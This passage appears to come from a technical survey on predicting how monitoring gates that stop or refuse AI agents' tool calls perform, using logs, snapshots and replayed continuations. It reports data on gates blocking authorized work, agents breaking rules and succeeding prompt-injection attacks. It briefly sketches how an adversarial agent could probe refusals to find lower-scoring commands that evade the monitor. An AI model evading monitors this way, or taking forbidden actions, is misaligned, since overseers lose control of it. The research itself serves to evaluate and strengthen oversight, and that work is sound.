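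They measured the cost of this omission with certified ceilings. A certified ceiling is the highest harm rate that remains plausible given the results, at 95% confidence. With 12 harmful episodes out of 300, it is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{300}{k}p^k(1-p)^{300-k}=0.05$$

or about 6.4%. If the harm rate were any higher, the chance of seeing 12 or fewer harmful episodes would be less than 5%. When the log doesn't record when harm occurred, the analyst has to count every stopped episode in which harm could have come before the stop. The count rises from 12 to 37, and the ceiling from 6.4% to 15.9%.

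| Log | Ceiling when the log records harm at each step | Ceiling when it records only whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Bash, 300 episodes | 6.4% | 15.9% |
| Bash, 1,000 episodes | 5.1% | 11.1% |
| Bash, stronger agent | 25.3% | 35.3% |
| Airline | 48.7% | 51.1% |

Suppose an organisation accepts a gate only if it can show that harm is at most 10%. It could approve the gate from the first log only if that log recorded when harm occurred, even though the agent's behaviour is the same either way. It also couldn't approve the gate from the log of 1,000 episodes without timing, although that log is more than three times as large.

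An organisation can sometimes recover an entry missing from its log. In the airline tasks, the state of the database depends only on the calls the agent executed, so Zhao and colleagues could recover the timing of harm in all 1,200 episodes by rerunning their checker on the recorded calls. On the bash log of 300 episodes, rerunning the monitor reproduced all 3,589 risk scores, so the log could have omitted the scores as long as it kept the monitor's inputs. The old gate's decisions are unnecessary too, since it let everything run. The timing of harm was the only entry whose removal raised the ceiling in these tests, but the researchers don't claim that this holds for other systems.

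### Why a stricter gate's log can't settle a looser gate

This method can predict the effect of a gate that is stricter than the one used during logging, because a stricter gate only ends episodes sooner. An ungated log therefore works for any stopping gate, and a log recorded with a threshold of 0.94 works for any lower threshold. The method doesn't work for a higher threshold. If the logged gate ended an episode at a score of 0.97 and the new one allows scores up to 0.99, the agent would continue, but the log has no record of what it would do next.

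Suppose an organisation had recorded the 100 invented episodes with the gate on. The log would contain 30 stopped episodes, 28 without harm. If a looser gate let 20 of those 28 continue, the harm rate could be anywhere from 6% (if none became harmful) to 26% (if all did). Collecting more episodes with the same strict gate wouldn't narrow this range, because any episodes it stopped would also end there.

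In an extreme case from Zhao and colleagues, a gate blocks every call, and its owner wants to know what would happen if every call ran. The damage depends on whether the agent's information is out of date, and the log doesn't record that. The log would look the same whether 10% or 90% of the calls would cause damage.

They therefore recommend recording logs with the most permissive gate that is still safe, then replaying stricter gates on them. In a sandbox, this can mean no gate. In a live product, the organisation may be unwilling to let dangerous calls run just to complete its records, so it will often need new runs to find out whether it can loosen a gate.

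### Two agents with identical ungated logs

A log of ungated runs can also fail to predict what happens under a stricter gate if the agent continues after a block. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves this with two systems that each make two proposals per episode. In both systems, the first proposal breaks a rule with probability $q$, and the guard gives every proposal the same score, so the score can't show which proposals break the rule. If the first proposal runs, the second is always harmless, so the two systems produce identical ungated logs.

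They differ only after a block. In system A, the second proposal is again harmless. In system B, it breaks a rule with probability $p$. A gate that must prevent every violation has to block the first proposal in both systems, and in B it has to block the second as well. Ray measures the cost of a gate by the average number of harmless proposals it blocks in an episode:

$$\text{cost}_A=1-q\qquad\text{cost}_B=(1-q)+(1-p)$$

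With $q=0.2$ and $p=0.5$, the costs are 0.8 and 1.3. Any method that uses only ungated logs and guard scores would give the same answer for both systems, so it must be wrong about at least one.

This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' result. A stopping gate would end both systems' episodes at the first block, so neither would make a second proposal, and replaying the logs would give the correct result for both. The logs are insufficient here only because Ray's gate lets the agent continue after a block.

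Ray also compared runs of an agent with and without a gate on 389 attacked tasks from AgentDojo. With one guard, the attack succeeded only in the ungated run on 34 tasks and only in the gated run on 5. With a more permissive guard, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray treats the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next, though some of them could reflect ordinary variation between two runs of the same task. Either way, a replay of the ungated runs would have counted all 22 tasks as safe with the more permissive guard.

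## Predicting a gate that refuses a call and lets the agent continue

Ray's two systems produce identical ungated logs and differ only in what the agent does after a block. A retry gate's effect is hard to predict from such a log because the log doesn't show what the agent would do after a block. In the second half of their paper, Zhao and colleagues use the log for the episodes whose outcomes it settles. For the rest, they return the agent to the first refusal and let it continue.

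### What agents do after a refusal

The g-formula cannot predict a retry gate's effect from a log of ungated episodes. It requires everything the agent reads under the new gate to have also appeared in the log, and this fails at the first refusal because no ungated episode contains a refusal message.

Live runs suggest that guessing how an agent will react to a refusal would be risky, because reactions vary widely. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational attacks on tool-using assistants, includes 1,242 harmless episodes behind a guard that enforces a written policy. The guard blocked 322 calls that the task authorized. Of these, 175 went through later, once the assistant completed a missing step such as asking for confirmation. The other 147 never went through, and 100 of the 101 episodes in which they occurred failed.

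*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examines what happens after AttriGuard, the defence that asks the agent for each action a second time, blocks an action. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized actions, and the agent went on to reach the authorized outcome in 12 of those cases. It also blocked 9 authorized actions, and the agent did not reach the authorized outcome in any of those cases.

The agent's reaction may also depend on how the gate handles retries. The gate in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) returns a message describing what is wrong with the call, such as a missing user ID, and allows a set number of retries. After that, it blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. A prediction for this gate might not hold for one with a different message or retry limit.

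### The least and greatest harm a log allows

The log does set limits on how much harm could remain under a retry gate. Zhao and colleagues' main experiment runs the stronger agent, Qwen3.5 27B, in the bash sandbox. They recorded 7,200 episodes without a gate and used them to predict the effects of two retry gates that differ only in their thresholds. The lenient gate would refuse at least one call in 14% of the episodes, and the strict gate in 41%.

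The log doesn't always show whether an episode would have ended in harm. Under Manski's approach, counting all such unsettled episodes as harmless gives the lowest possible harm rate, and counting them all as harmful gives the highest. An episode in which harm occurred before the first refusal is harmful either way. If the first refusal falls on the last step, the agent has no chance to act again, so that episode's outcome is also known from the log.

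The table applies this to the strict gate. The figures 311, 2,526 and 419 are calculated from the published totals and rates, and could be off by one because one episode's outcome is unknown.

| What replay finds | Episodes | Fewest harmful | Most harmful | Harmful after running the continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate refuses nothing | 4,271 | 387 | 387 | 387 |
| First refusal at the last step | 92 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
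| Earlier refusal, harm already done | 311 | 311 | 311 | 311 |
| Earlier refusal, no harm yet | 2,526 | 0 | 2,526 | 419 |
| Total | 7,200 | 721 | 3,247 | 1,140 |

The limits are therefore

$$\frac{721}{7200}\approx0.100\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{3247}{7200}\approx0.451$$

The rate would be 10.0% if the agent gives up after its first refusal, and 45.1% if it breaks a rule whenever a refusal leaves it another step. Both kinds of agent could have produced the same ungated log, so either rate could be the true one.

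Without a gate, 34.5% of the episodes were harmful. We therefore can't rule out from the log that the strict gate makes harm more common. With the lenient gate, the harm rate would be between 24.4% and 34.5%, so that gate might prevent a good part of the harm or practically none.

The more often a gate would stop a call, the fewer task outcomes an evaluator can determine from an ungated log. On the DTap benchmark, Sankar and colleagues found that 76% of ungated harmless episodes contain a call that LEANGUARD would stop. If LEANGUARD lets the agent continue after stopping a call, an evaluator can determine task success from the ungated log in only the remaining quarter or so of harmless episodes.

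### Running only what follows the first refusal

Zhao and colleagues call their remedy targeted execution.

1. While recording the ungated log, the software saves a snapshot of the sandbox before every call whose monitor score exceeds a low cut-off.
2. The evaluator replays the new gate's rule and finds the first call it would refuse in each episode.
3. The software restores the sandbox to that point and rebuilds the agent's context from the logged messages.
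4. The software refuses the call, and the agent continues with the new gate in force until the episode ends.
5. The evaluator adds these results to the episodes that the log had already settled.

For the strict gate, the agent went on to cause harm in 419 of the 2,526 open episodes, or about one in six. The last column of the table gives the estimate:

$$\frac{387+23+311+419}{7200}\approx0.158$$

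This is valid only if a restored agent behaves as it would have in a live run from the same point. The agent needs the same files and context, and the same number of steps and tokens left.

Each snapshot took 3.1 seconds to save, and all 16,456 took up 441 GB. One set served both gates because the cut-off was not tied to either. Zhao and colleagues later worked out that they could have stored far fewer. If an episode's calls score 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, for example, the call scoring 0.5 can never be the first one refused, because any threshold low enough to refuse it would already have refused the call scoring 0.6. A snapshot is therefore useful only before a call that scores higher than all earlier ones, and only if the harm outcome is still undecided. Under that rule, 6,332 snapshots taking up 173 GB would have been enough to predict harm.

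*Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), which studies when to intervene in an agent's work, also runs continuations from chosen points, but it runs every option from each point: letting the agent continue, intervening, or quitting. Zhao and colleagues run only the continuation after a refusal, because the log already contains what happened when the call ran.

Another option is to refuse some calls while collecting the log. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) assigns interventions at random during an agent's run, so the log includes what follows them. It distinguishes the effect of one intervention when later ones remain random from its effect when no others follow, and estimates the effect of a whole intervention policy separately. The same distinction applies to a retry gate, because if an agent repeats a refused call, a single refusal may prevent no harm, while a gate that refuses every repetition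 prevents it.

### Predicted and live harm for two gates

Zhao and colleagues fixed their predictions before reading any live results, then ran 7,200 live episodes with each gate. They had set a margin of 1.5 percentage points in advance.

| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a refusal, from the log | 1,032 | 2,929 |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
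| Harm, from the log and continuations | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm, from live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Live minus predicted, in points (90% interval) | 0.3 to 1.4 | 0.1 to 1.3 |

Both intervals lie within the margin, so both predictions passed. This is stronger evidence than the agreement found for stopping gates, because the researchers could not deduce from the log alone what the agent would do after a refusal.

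Both intervals also exclude zero, so live harm was probably a little higher than predicted. The restored runs may have missed something that affects harm in live runs. Both predictions also use the same log, so an unusually harmless batch of logged episodes would lower both.

The method also worked in two smaller tests with Qwen3 14B, each with 1,200 episodes. In the bash sandbox, the log alone could only place the harm rate between 2.3% and 42.2%. With the continuations, the predicted rate was 2.9%, and the live rate was 3.0%. In the airline tasks, the researchers restored the booking database by repeating the logged changes, and they predicted 49.8% harm. Live harm was higher than predicted in these tests too, but only by one episode in each, which is too small a difference to show whether the predictions are biased.

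The researchers had also written an approval rule in advance: a gate passes only if harm is at most 25% and task success at least 37%, each with 95% confidence. The log alone did not contain enough information to apply the rule to either gate. With the continuations, the lenient gate failed and the strict one passed, and the live runs led to the same decisions.

In live end-to-end runs, the lenient gate reduced harm by 5.7 percentage points (6.5 predicted) and the strict gate by 17.9 (18.6 predicted).

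### Three shortcuts that use only the log

An analyst without snapshots might make an assumption about what happens after a refusal. In the earlier four-call episode, where the gate rejects the third call, the analyst could assume that the episode ends there, so only calls 1 and 2 run. The analyst could also ignore the gate, so that all four calls run, or skip only the refused call, so that calls 1, 2 and 4 run. In a live run, though, the agent would read the refusal and might propose a call that isn't in the log.

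Zhao and colleagues tried all three on the two gates. They chose the last one after seeing the main results, but fixed its definition before calculating it.

| Assumption | Lenient gate: harm (error in points) | Strict gate: harm (error in points) | Gates approved at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal ends the episode | 24.4% (−4.3) | 10.0% (−6.5) | Lenient |
| The gate has no effect | 34.5% (+5.7) | 34.5% (+17.9) | Neither |
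| The agent skips the refused call and otherwise does the same | 31.1% (+2.3) | 19.0% (+2.5) | Strict |

Treating a refusal as the end of the episode leads to the wrong decision on both gates. It approves the lenient gate by predicting a harm rate just under the 25% ceiling, although the live rate was 28.8%. It rejects the strict gate because it counts every refused episode as a failed task, which lowers predicted success to 33.4%. Allowing for sampling error would prevent the wrong approval but not the wrong rejection.

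This shortcut also predicts a 10-point reduction in harm for the lenient gate, when the live reduction was 5.7 points. In the airline tasks, the discrepancy is larger relative to the gate's live effect. A stopping gate had lowered harm there from 51.2% to 46.2%, but a retry gate with the same threshold lowered it only to 49.8%. Letting the agent continue therefore removed most of the gate's effect on harm, which an analyst who treated refusals as stops would have missed.

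Skipping the refused calls in the log leads to the right decision for both gates, but it overstates harm by more than the 1.5-point margin. The rest of each logged episode followed a call that had run, and in live runs the agents did somewhat less harm after a refusal than they did in those logs. With a harm ceiling of 18% instead of 25%, this method would have led to rejecting the strict gate, even though its live runs would have met the ceiling.

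### What the continuations cost

Running every continuation for both gates took 31,706 agent calls, 15% of the 204,875 calls in the two live tests. The live tests were larger than the approval decisions required, so the reduction in calls would be smaller compared with live tests of the necessary size.

Zhao and colleagues therefore drew random subsets of the live episodes to see how small a live test could have been. With 2,232 episodes per gate, about 92% of the subsets led to the correct decision on both gates. A test of that size would use twice as many agent calls as the continuations. They made this comparison after the experiment, and it applies to these two gates and this approval rule.

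It also assumes that the log exists. Recording the log took another 102,779 calls, so an organisation without one would spend about twice as much on the log and continuations as on the smaller live test. The method saves money for an organisation that has the log and snapshots, or that expects to evaluate many gates with them.

Leaving out episodes whose results are already known reduces the number that must be run. For the strict gate, the harm rate among the open episodes was 16.6%, and it would have to reach 42.7% for total harm to reach the 25% ceiling. Those two rates are much easier to tell apart than 15.8% and 25%, the corresponding rates for live episodes.

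Zhao and colleagues give a lower bound on the average number of runs. If the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of approving a gate that is too harmful and wants at least a 90% chance of approving this one, the bound is

$$\frac{\mathrm{kl}(0.90,\,0.05)}{\mathrm{kl}(p,\bar p)},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(a,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Here $p$ is the actual harm rate in the runs, and $\bar p$ is the rate at which total harm would reach the ceiling. The function $\mathrm{kl}$ measures how easy it is to tell two rates apart from data. The bound is about 15 continuations or 96 live episodes, assuming perfect restoration and a log large enough to give the shares of settled and open episodes exactly.

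The real decisions needed far more runs, probably because of the task success requirement, which the strict gate met by only about two points.

### How much a restoration error can matter

If restored runs differ from live ones, the estimate can be wrong however many continuations the evaluator runs. Zhao and colleagues prove a simple limit on the damage:

$$|\text{estimated harm}-\text{true harm}|\le\varepsilon\gamma$$

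Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of episodes that continue after a refusal. The restoration error $\gamma$ is the largest difference in the probability of any outcome between a restored run and a live run. If an agent would cause harm in 25% of live runs from some point but only 20% of restored runs, $\gamma$ is at least 0.05.

For the strict gate, with 41% of episodes continuing, a restoration error of 0.05 could shift the harm estimate by at most

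$$0.41\times0.05\approx0.02$$

or 2 percentage points. For the lenient gate, which refuses a call in 14% of episodes, the limit would be 0.7 points.

The same rule shows how much restoration error the approval could withstand. The log and continuations put the strict gate's harm at no more than 16.6% with 95% confidence, which is 8.4 points below the ceiling. Closing that gap would take a restoration error of about $0.084/0.41\approx0.20$. But the corresponding lower limit for task success was 38.9%, only 1.9 points above the requirement, so an error of just under 0.05 could overturn the approval, much less than the harm estimate alone would suggest.

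These are worst cases, because the rule allows for every error to point the same way. The match with live runs doesn't prove that $\gamma$ was small, because restored runs might be too harmful from some points and too harmless from others, with the errors cancelling in the total. Zhao and colleagues directly checked only the files in the sandbox. In an earlier version of the experiment, all ten of their trial restorations from later steps failed, so they had only bounds for those episodes.

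### Longer episodes and a new model

Longer episodes give a retry gate more chances to refuse a call, so the log determines the outcome of fewer episodes under that gate. In the log of 600 episodes with a 40-step limit, the gate would have refused nothing in 77% of episodes if they had ended after one step, compared with 57% at 40 steps. At 40 steps, the harm rate under the gate could have been anywhere from 4.3% to 47.3%. The lower end equals the predicted harm rate for a stopping gate, which stayed the same from 15 steps onwards.

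The log did not help predict the effect of changing the model instead of the gate. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 27B the logged inputs and random seeds of 99 episodes recorded with Qwen3 14B, and it reproduced none of them. The original model, rerun under the same conditions, reproduced all 99.

That doesn't show that the new model is more dangerous, or even that it would complete different tasks. Any difference in its output counts as a deviation, because the agent reads its own earlier text at every later step. But once the outputs differ, the log no longer shows what would happen next, so an organisation changing models would need to run a live test from the first step.

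Changes to the serving software had nearly the same effect. Running the model's calculations in a different way left 2 of the 99 episodes intact, and changing the numerical precision left 1 intact. So a company that moves its agent to new servers could lose the ability to replay its logs exactly, even with the same model name and weights.

### When a second agent continues the work

Continuations can also go wrong if the evaluator starts the agent in the wrong environment. Zhao and colleagues tested this without a gate, using two copies of one agent. The first worked on a task for up to 7 steps. The second then continued in the same workspace for up to 8 steps, without having seen the first one's conversation.

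In the live relay, the second agent broke a rule in 184 of 1,600 cases, or 11.5%. On the same tasks in a clean workspace, it broke a rule in 17.8% of cases. When it started from a snapshot of the workspace as the first agent had left it, the rate was about 11.8%, close to the live result.

The clean start made the second agent look more dangerous than it was in the relay, possibly because the first agent had already done some of the risky work. In a different system, a clean start could make the second agent look less dangerous than it is in the relay, for example if the first agent left behind a script that the second one ran.

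Testing the agents separately also misses how often they fail together. The first agent broke a rule in 16.9% of relays. If its failures were unrelated to the second agent's, both would break a rule in

$$0.169\times0.115\approx0.019$$

or 1.9% of relays. The actual figure was 8.5%, presumably because some tasks invite violations from any agent. Assuming independence would therefore overstate the share of relays with at least one violation, at 26.5% instead of 19.9%.

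### Announcing the gate

All these predictions assume that the agent doesn't know about the gate until the gate acts. To see what happens when the agent knows beforehand, Zhao and colleagues returned to a stopping gate and ran 400 tasks under three conditions: without the gate, with it, and with it announced in the agent's prompt.

The announced gate stopped 181 of 400 episodes and the unannounced one stopped 153, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 12.0). Replay from the ungated log predicted about 152 stops, which was accurate for the unannounced gate but too low for the announced one. Announcing the gate had no visible benefit. Each of the three conditions had 10 harmful episodes, though that is too few to detect a modest change.

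It is unclear whether the agent was reacting to the idea of a gate. Any extra text in the prompt can change a model's behaviour, and the experiment did not test an irrelevant announcement of similar length. The prediction has the same problem either way, because the announcement changes the agent's first input and the log no longer represents the new system.

With a retry gate, the agent learns about the gate from the first refusal, and the continuations include the agent's reaction to it. But if the prompt also describes the gate, as Codex's prompt describes its sandbox, the evaluator would need live runs or ungated logs recorded with the same description in the prompt.

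The agents in these experiments were also not trying to evade oversight. They were all Qwen models with 14 or 27 billion parameters, working in a shell sandbox or an airline booking system. An agent trying to cause harm could use each refusal to learn which commands the monitor scores highly, then look for one that does the same damage with a lower score. Continuations recorded from a cooperative agent would not show this behavior.

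## Checking that a resumed episode behaves like the original

The retry-gate predictions assume that an agent resumed from a snapshot acts as it would have in a live run, but Zhao and colleagues directly checked only the files in the sandbox. The tools may still respond differently, the agent may have more steps left than it should, and the model will usually sample different text even when everything else is right. An evaluator who overlooks these differences may attribute them to the gate.

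### What has to be restored

Restoring files and databases can fail without warning. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, a workshop paper from Salesforce, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) describe copying saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The program kept using an older copy in memory and reported no error. They noticed only because they compared a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, before and after. Once they cleared the copy in memory, all 25 restorations behaved identically.

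A resumed agent needs the same messages in its context and the same remaining budget as the original. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) varied the limit on conversation length in *BLINDSPOT*, a benchmark of long conversations between an agent and a simulated user. GPT-4o completed a forbidden action in 5% of cases with a limit of one turn and in 22% at full length. If an evaluator resumes an agent at turn 12 of 15 with a new limit of 15 turns, the agent gets more chances to do harm than it had in the original episode.

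Resuming an episode with today's date instead of the original date could turn a valid approval into an expired one. This matters for BLINDSPOT because some of its attacks reuse an approval that is no longer valid.

A simulated user also has a state to restore. BLINDSPOT's user counts the agent's refusals and changes its argument after each one. When the researchers hid the agent's replies from the user, GPT-4o's rate of forbidden actions fell from 22% to 11%. Replaying the user's recorded messages after a new refusal would remove some of the user's pressure on the agent and could make the gate look safer than it is.

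The evaluator also has to reproduce the model's serving configuration, which logs can record incorrectly. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) studies repeated runs on invented financial tasks. Its logs listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests had never set a temperature, so copying the logged value would have produced a different configuration.

Exact reproduction may be impossible when another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model the same requests again with the same random seed, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 matched. With a hosted model, an evaluator may therefore have to compare how often each outcome occurs over many runs.

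### Cached responses and re-executed actions

Replay software can get its tool results by serving stored responses or by executing the recorded actions again.

The simplest cache is a list of responses served in their original order. Khatchadourian points out that this fails once the agent asks a different question, so the experiment needs a rule for calls that match nothing in the cache. His data include an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 handled the same faulty trade record three times.

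| Run | Tool calls, in order | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error details, earlier fixes, earlier fixes, reference data, escalate | Quarantine |
| 2 and 3 | Error details, reference data, earlier fixes, earlier fixes, earlier fixes | Quarantine |

If run 2 received its responses from a list recorded in run 1, its request for reference data would return information about earlier fixes. Such differences between runs are common even when nobody has changed anything. Across 50 cases of this type, Sonnet made the same decision in all three runs 84% of the time, but called the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time.

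*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) is a program for testing agents against faulty tools. It runs the agent once normally and stores each response under the tool's name and the call's arguments and index. It then runs the agent again with one response changed, for example to a timeout. Matching calls get the stored response, and once the agent diverges, later calls go to the real tools.

Mixing stored and live responses works well for tools that only read data. But if the first run deleted a file, the file would be missing when the second run made a live call, even if the agent hadn't deleted it this time. Mazumder and Lia intend live comparisons for read-only or sandboxed servers, because the first run executes real calls. This seriously limits tests of gates, since the calls a gate is meant to stop often change something.

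Re-executing the recorded actions keeps the environment consistent with them. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a system in which one model improves another agent's prompts and tools, uses this to diagnose failures. One tool runs the recorded actions again to see whether the failure recurs. Another removes or replaces a single step and replays the rest.

Re-executing all the recorded steps with one changed can show whether the failure depended on that step, but the agent makes no new choices after the change. An evaluator who tested a gate this way would be assuming that the agent skips the refused call and otherwise does the same, an assumption that overstated harm for both retry gates. To include the agent's reaction, the evaluator can re-execute only the steps before the change and then let the model continue.

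### Snapshots that match each other but not the live run

Loading a snapshot is usually quicker than re-executing a long episode, but the snapshot may leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested for such omissions in an environment where tool calls fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so any difference between the original and resumed episodes had to come from the environment.

One test compared 24 restored states with the live runs they were saved from. Every restored copy had the correct hash, and five copies of each state always behaved the same as one another. But the copies diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed.

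The snapshots did not record the environment's position in its random number sequence. Suppose the sequence makes the first and seventh calls fail, and a snapshot is taken after five calls. In the live run, the next call would succeed and the one after it would fail, but a copy that restarted the sequence would get a failure and then a success. Five copies would all have the same error, so comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

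Saving the position in the random sequence removed every difference. Re-executing the recorded actions from the start with the same seed also removed every difference, because this moves the sequence forward.

The script retried each failed call until it succeeded, so every run ended with the same score, and comparing only final scores would have missed the problem. Nobody has measured whether such differences change what a model does, but an unexpected tool failure could easily lead an agent to try something else.

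### ReplayRCA: changing one action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) combines re-execution with a live continuation. In its benchmark, a model receives the record of a failed run and must propose one action that would have rescued it. The runs come from a simulated online shop where an agent handles refunds, product recalls and stock. The shop's tools always respond the same way to the same action in the same state, and a program checks the final records.

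1. The software resets the shop, re-executes every action before the chosen step, and checks that each result matches the record byte for byte.
2. It executes the replacement action and adds the result to the agent's context.
3. The same agent continues with the same settings until it finishes or runs out of steps. The software repeats this five times.
4. The software then does the same with the agent's original action in place of the replacement. This is the placebo.

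The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_j(t,a')-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

Here $t$ is the chosen step, $a_t$ is the original action, and $a'$ is the replacement. $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ completes the task and 0 otherwise, and $k=5$.

In one failed run of 44 steps, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the checker found the e-mail to the customer missing or incomplete. The table shows three of the suggested corrections.

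| Step | Replacement action | Successes with replacement | Successes with placebo | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 42 | Change the amount of a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| 43 | Send a different e-mail | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |

The placebo continuations, in which the agent issued its original refund again, suggest that changing the refund did damage. Three of the five succeeded, probably because the agent wrote a new e-mail and sometimes got it right, while all five continuations with the changed refund failed. The original run also failed, so comparing the changed continuations only with that run would suggest that the change made no difference. With five continuations of each kind, a gap between 0 and 3 successes could still be chance.

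### How often unchanged runs end differently

The placebo is necessary because the agent samples new text after the restart, and this alone can change the outcome. To select test items, Canale and Soulis took 78 failed runs and 65 successful ones and resumed each one five times at its first irreversible step, such as a refund, keeping the original action. They kept a failed run only if at most one continuation succeeded, and a successful run only if at least four did.

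This left 62 failures and 41 successes. The other 24 successful runs, more than a third of all successes, failed at least twice in five attempts when resumed unchanged. One recorded outcome is therefore a poor guide to what the agent would usually do from the point where the run resumes.

For the 62 retained failures, placebo success averaged 3.5% at that step, but the selection made that figure low. When resumed from randomly chosen steps, the same runs succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, a "correction" that changed nothing would appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

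The size of the placebo effect also depends on where the run resumes. At the steps chosen by the 13 models in the benchmark, the placebo succeeded 19% of the time when the run resumed in its first quarter and between 2% and 9% of the time when it resumed later. It never succeeded at the final step, where the agent has nothing left to decide. Earlier restarts let the agent remake more decisions, though the runs also differ between these groups.

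The best-scoring model had a raw success rate of 55.8% and, after subtracting the placebo result, a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points. The correction is small because the benchmark had already excluded failures that the agent often recovered from by itself.

AgentCheck has no placebo of this kind, and its results suggest that one would be useful. With no mitigation, Llama 3.3 70B passed 8 of 10 server-error tests in the main comparison but only 5 of 10 in the baseline for a later experiment. In that later experiment, it passed all 10 with a filter for injected instructions, although the filter does nothing about server errors. Mazumder and Lia report identical results when they repeated 36 scenarios, so the difference between the two baselines may come from a change between the experiments rather than random variation. In either case, the filter is unlikely to have caused the apparent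 gain of 5.

### A placebo for testing a gate

The design of ReplayRCA could be used to test a gate, although ReplayRCA doesn't test one and none of its branches contains a refusal message. The following application is an inference from its method.

The evaluator restores an episode to just before a call that the gate would refuse. In one branch the call runs, and in the other the agent receives a refusal. The agent continues several times from each, with the gate off in the first branch and on in the second. With $H_j=1$ if continuation $j$ ends in harm, the estimated harm prevented from that point is

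$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}H_j(\text{allow})-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}H_j(\text{refuse})$$

The branch where the call runs is the placebo. Suppose an evaluator resumes 100 recorded episodes that ended in harm. Harm occurs in 60% of continuations when the call runs and 40% when the gate refuses it. The gate seems to prevent 60 harms per 100 episodes when compared with the records, but 40 of those would have disappeared just from running the agent again, so it prevents 20 compared with the placebo.

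This problem arises because the evaluator selected the episodes by their outcome. If the evaluator instead includes every episode in which the gate would refuse a call, as Zhao and colleagues did, the recorded outcomes are a fair baseline on average, provided the restoration is accurate.

A placebo, in which runs are restored without a refusal, could still have been useful because live harm was slightly higher than predicted for both gates. If the placebo runs had also been less harmful than the log, restoration would have been a likely cause. Subtracting the placebo result removes an error caused by restoration only if the error affects runs with and without a refusal equally.

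The agent's history also has to match the state of the environment. If the evaluator resumed an episode from a point after a file was deleted and inserted a refusal, the agent would read that the deletion had been blocked but find the file gone. Branching before the deletion call avoids this mismatch. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about a similar one, where the evaluator corrects an error in the agent's history but doesn't undo the damage it caused.

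The gate's own rule should determine where the branches begin, because a gate has to act before the episode's outcome is known. To measure how much hindsight can matter, Canale and Soulis had four models choose corrections twice, once after reading the whole failed run and once as live supervisors, who saw only the run so far and could replace an action before an irreversible step. GPT-6.1 Sol's average repair was 45.2 points with the full record and 30.6 live. The other three models showed no clear difference.

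Extra continuations from the same episode add little precision, as is true of repeated runs of the same tasks in a live comparison. In ReplayRCA, using one continuation per branch instead of five changed the models' scores by 3.2 points on average. The 95% intervals extended about 10 points either way, mainly because there were only 62 failed runs.

### Comparing several responses from the same point

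A safety layer can also warn the agent or ask the user for approval. Resuming the same episode under each response would show which one works best from that point. BLINDSPOT has a component for this, which Asif and colleagues describe as alternative interventions at branch points. According to Canale and Soulis, its responses are blocking the action, rolling it back, requesting approval and escalating.

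BLINDSPOT also stores a hash of the environment before and after every step and replays each episode to check the hashes. The replay verifies what the tools did in the recorded episode, but not that an agent ever continued from the alternatives. The main results compare models, conversation lengths and types of simulated user but don't give outcomes for the different interventions, so they provide no evidence that a warning prevents more or less harm than a block. If the alternatives have only labels, those labels are predictions of what would happen.

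To run these branches, the evaluator would have to decide how the user answers a request for approval, and the result could depend entirely on that answer. In a branch with a warning, the evaluator would have to decide whether the call runs anyway or the agent first gets a chance to change it. All the branches could share one placebo, in which the call simply runs.

### What a perfect replay score establishes

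Suppose a replay program reproduces 250 out of 250 recorded runs, for a score of 1.0. If these are independent examples of the runs it will be used on, we can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than

$$1-0.05^{1/250}\approx1.2\%$$

of such runs. That would be useful to an auditor who wants to see exactly what an agent did. But if none of the 250 runs departs from its record, the score provides no evidence about what happens after a refusal. A program that serves cached responses can score 1.0 just by returning what it stored. In one test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 52 of the 56 calls they generated again had already left the recorded path, so there was nothing to compare them with.

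A replay score also depends on what it compares and how many runs it includes. In Khatchadourian's example, an agent returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The chance that all its answers agree is 73% with three runs and 43% with eight.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose testing any claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour by changing that part of the history and running the agent again. They also propose publishing a "replay certificate", which measures how closely restored runs match separate reference runs when nothing has been edited. If the claim depends on exact steps, the restored and reference runs should match under the same random draws. If it concerns how often an outcome occurs, the rates in the two sets of runs should agree within a margin fixed in advance.

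They also ask for evidence that the check can detect errors. Their hash check caught all 45 changes they deliberately made to saved states, but it couldn't detect that the position in the random sequence was missing, because the snapshot had never included it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss eight earlier methods that resume or re-execute agent runs, none of which reports the measurement its claims would need. They also had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three. These counts are rough because the models read summaries of the papers. The proposed standard is also untested, since neither of the paper's two experiments applies it in full.

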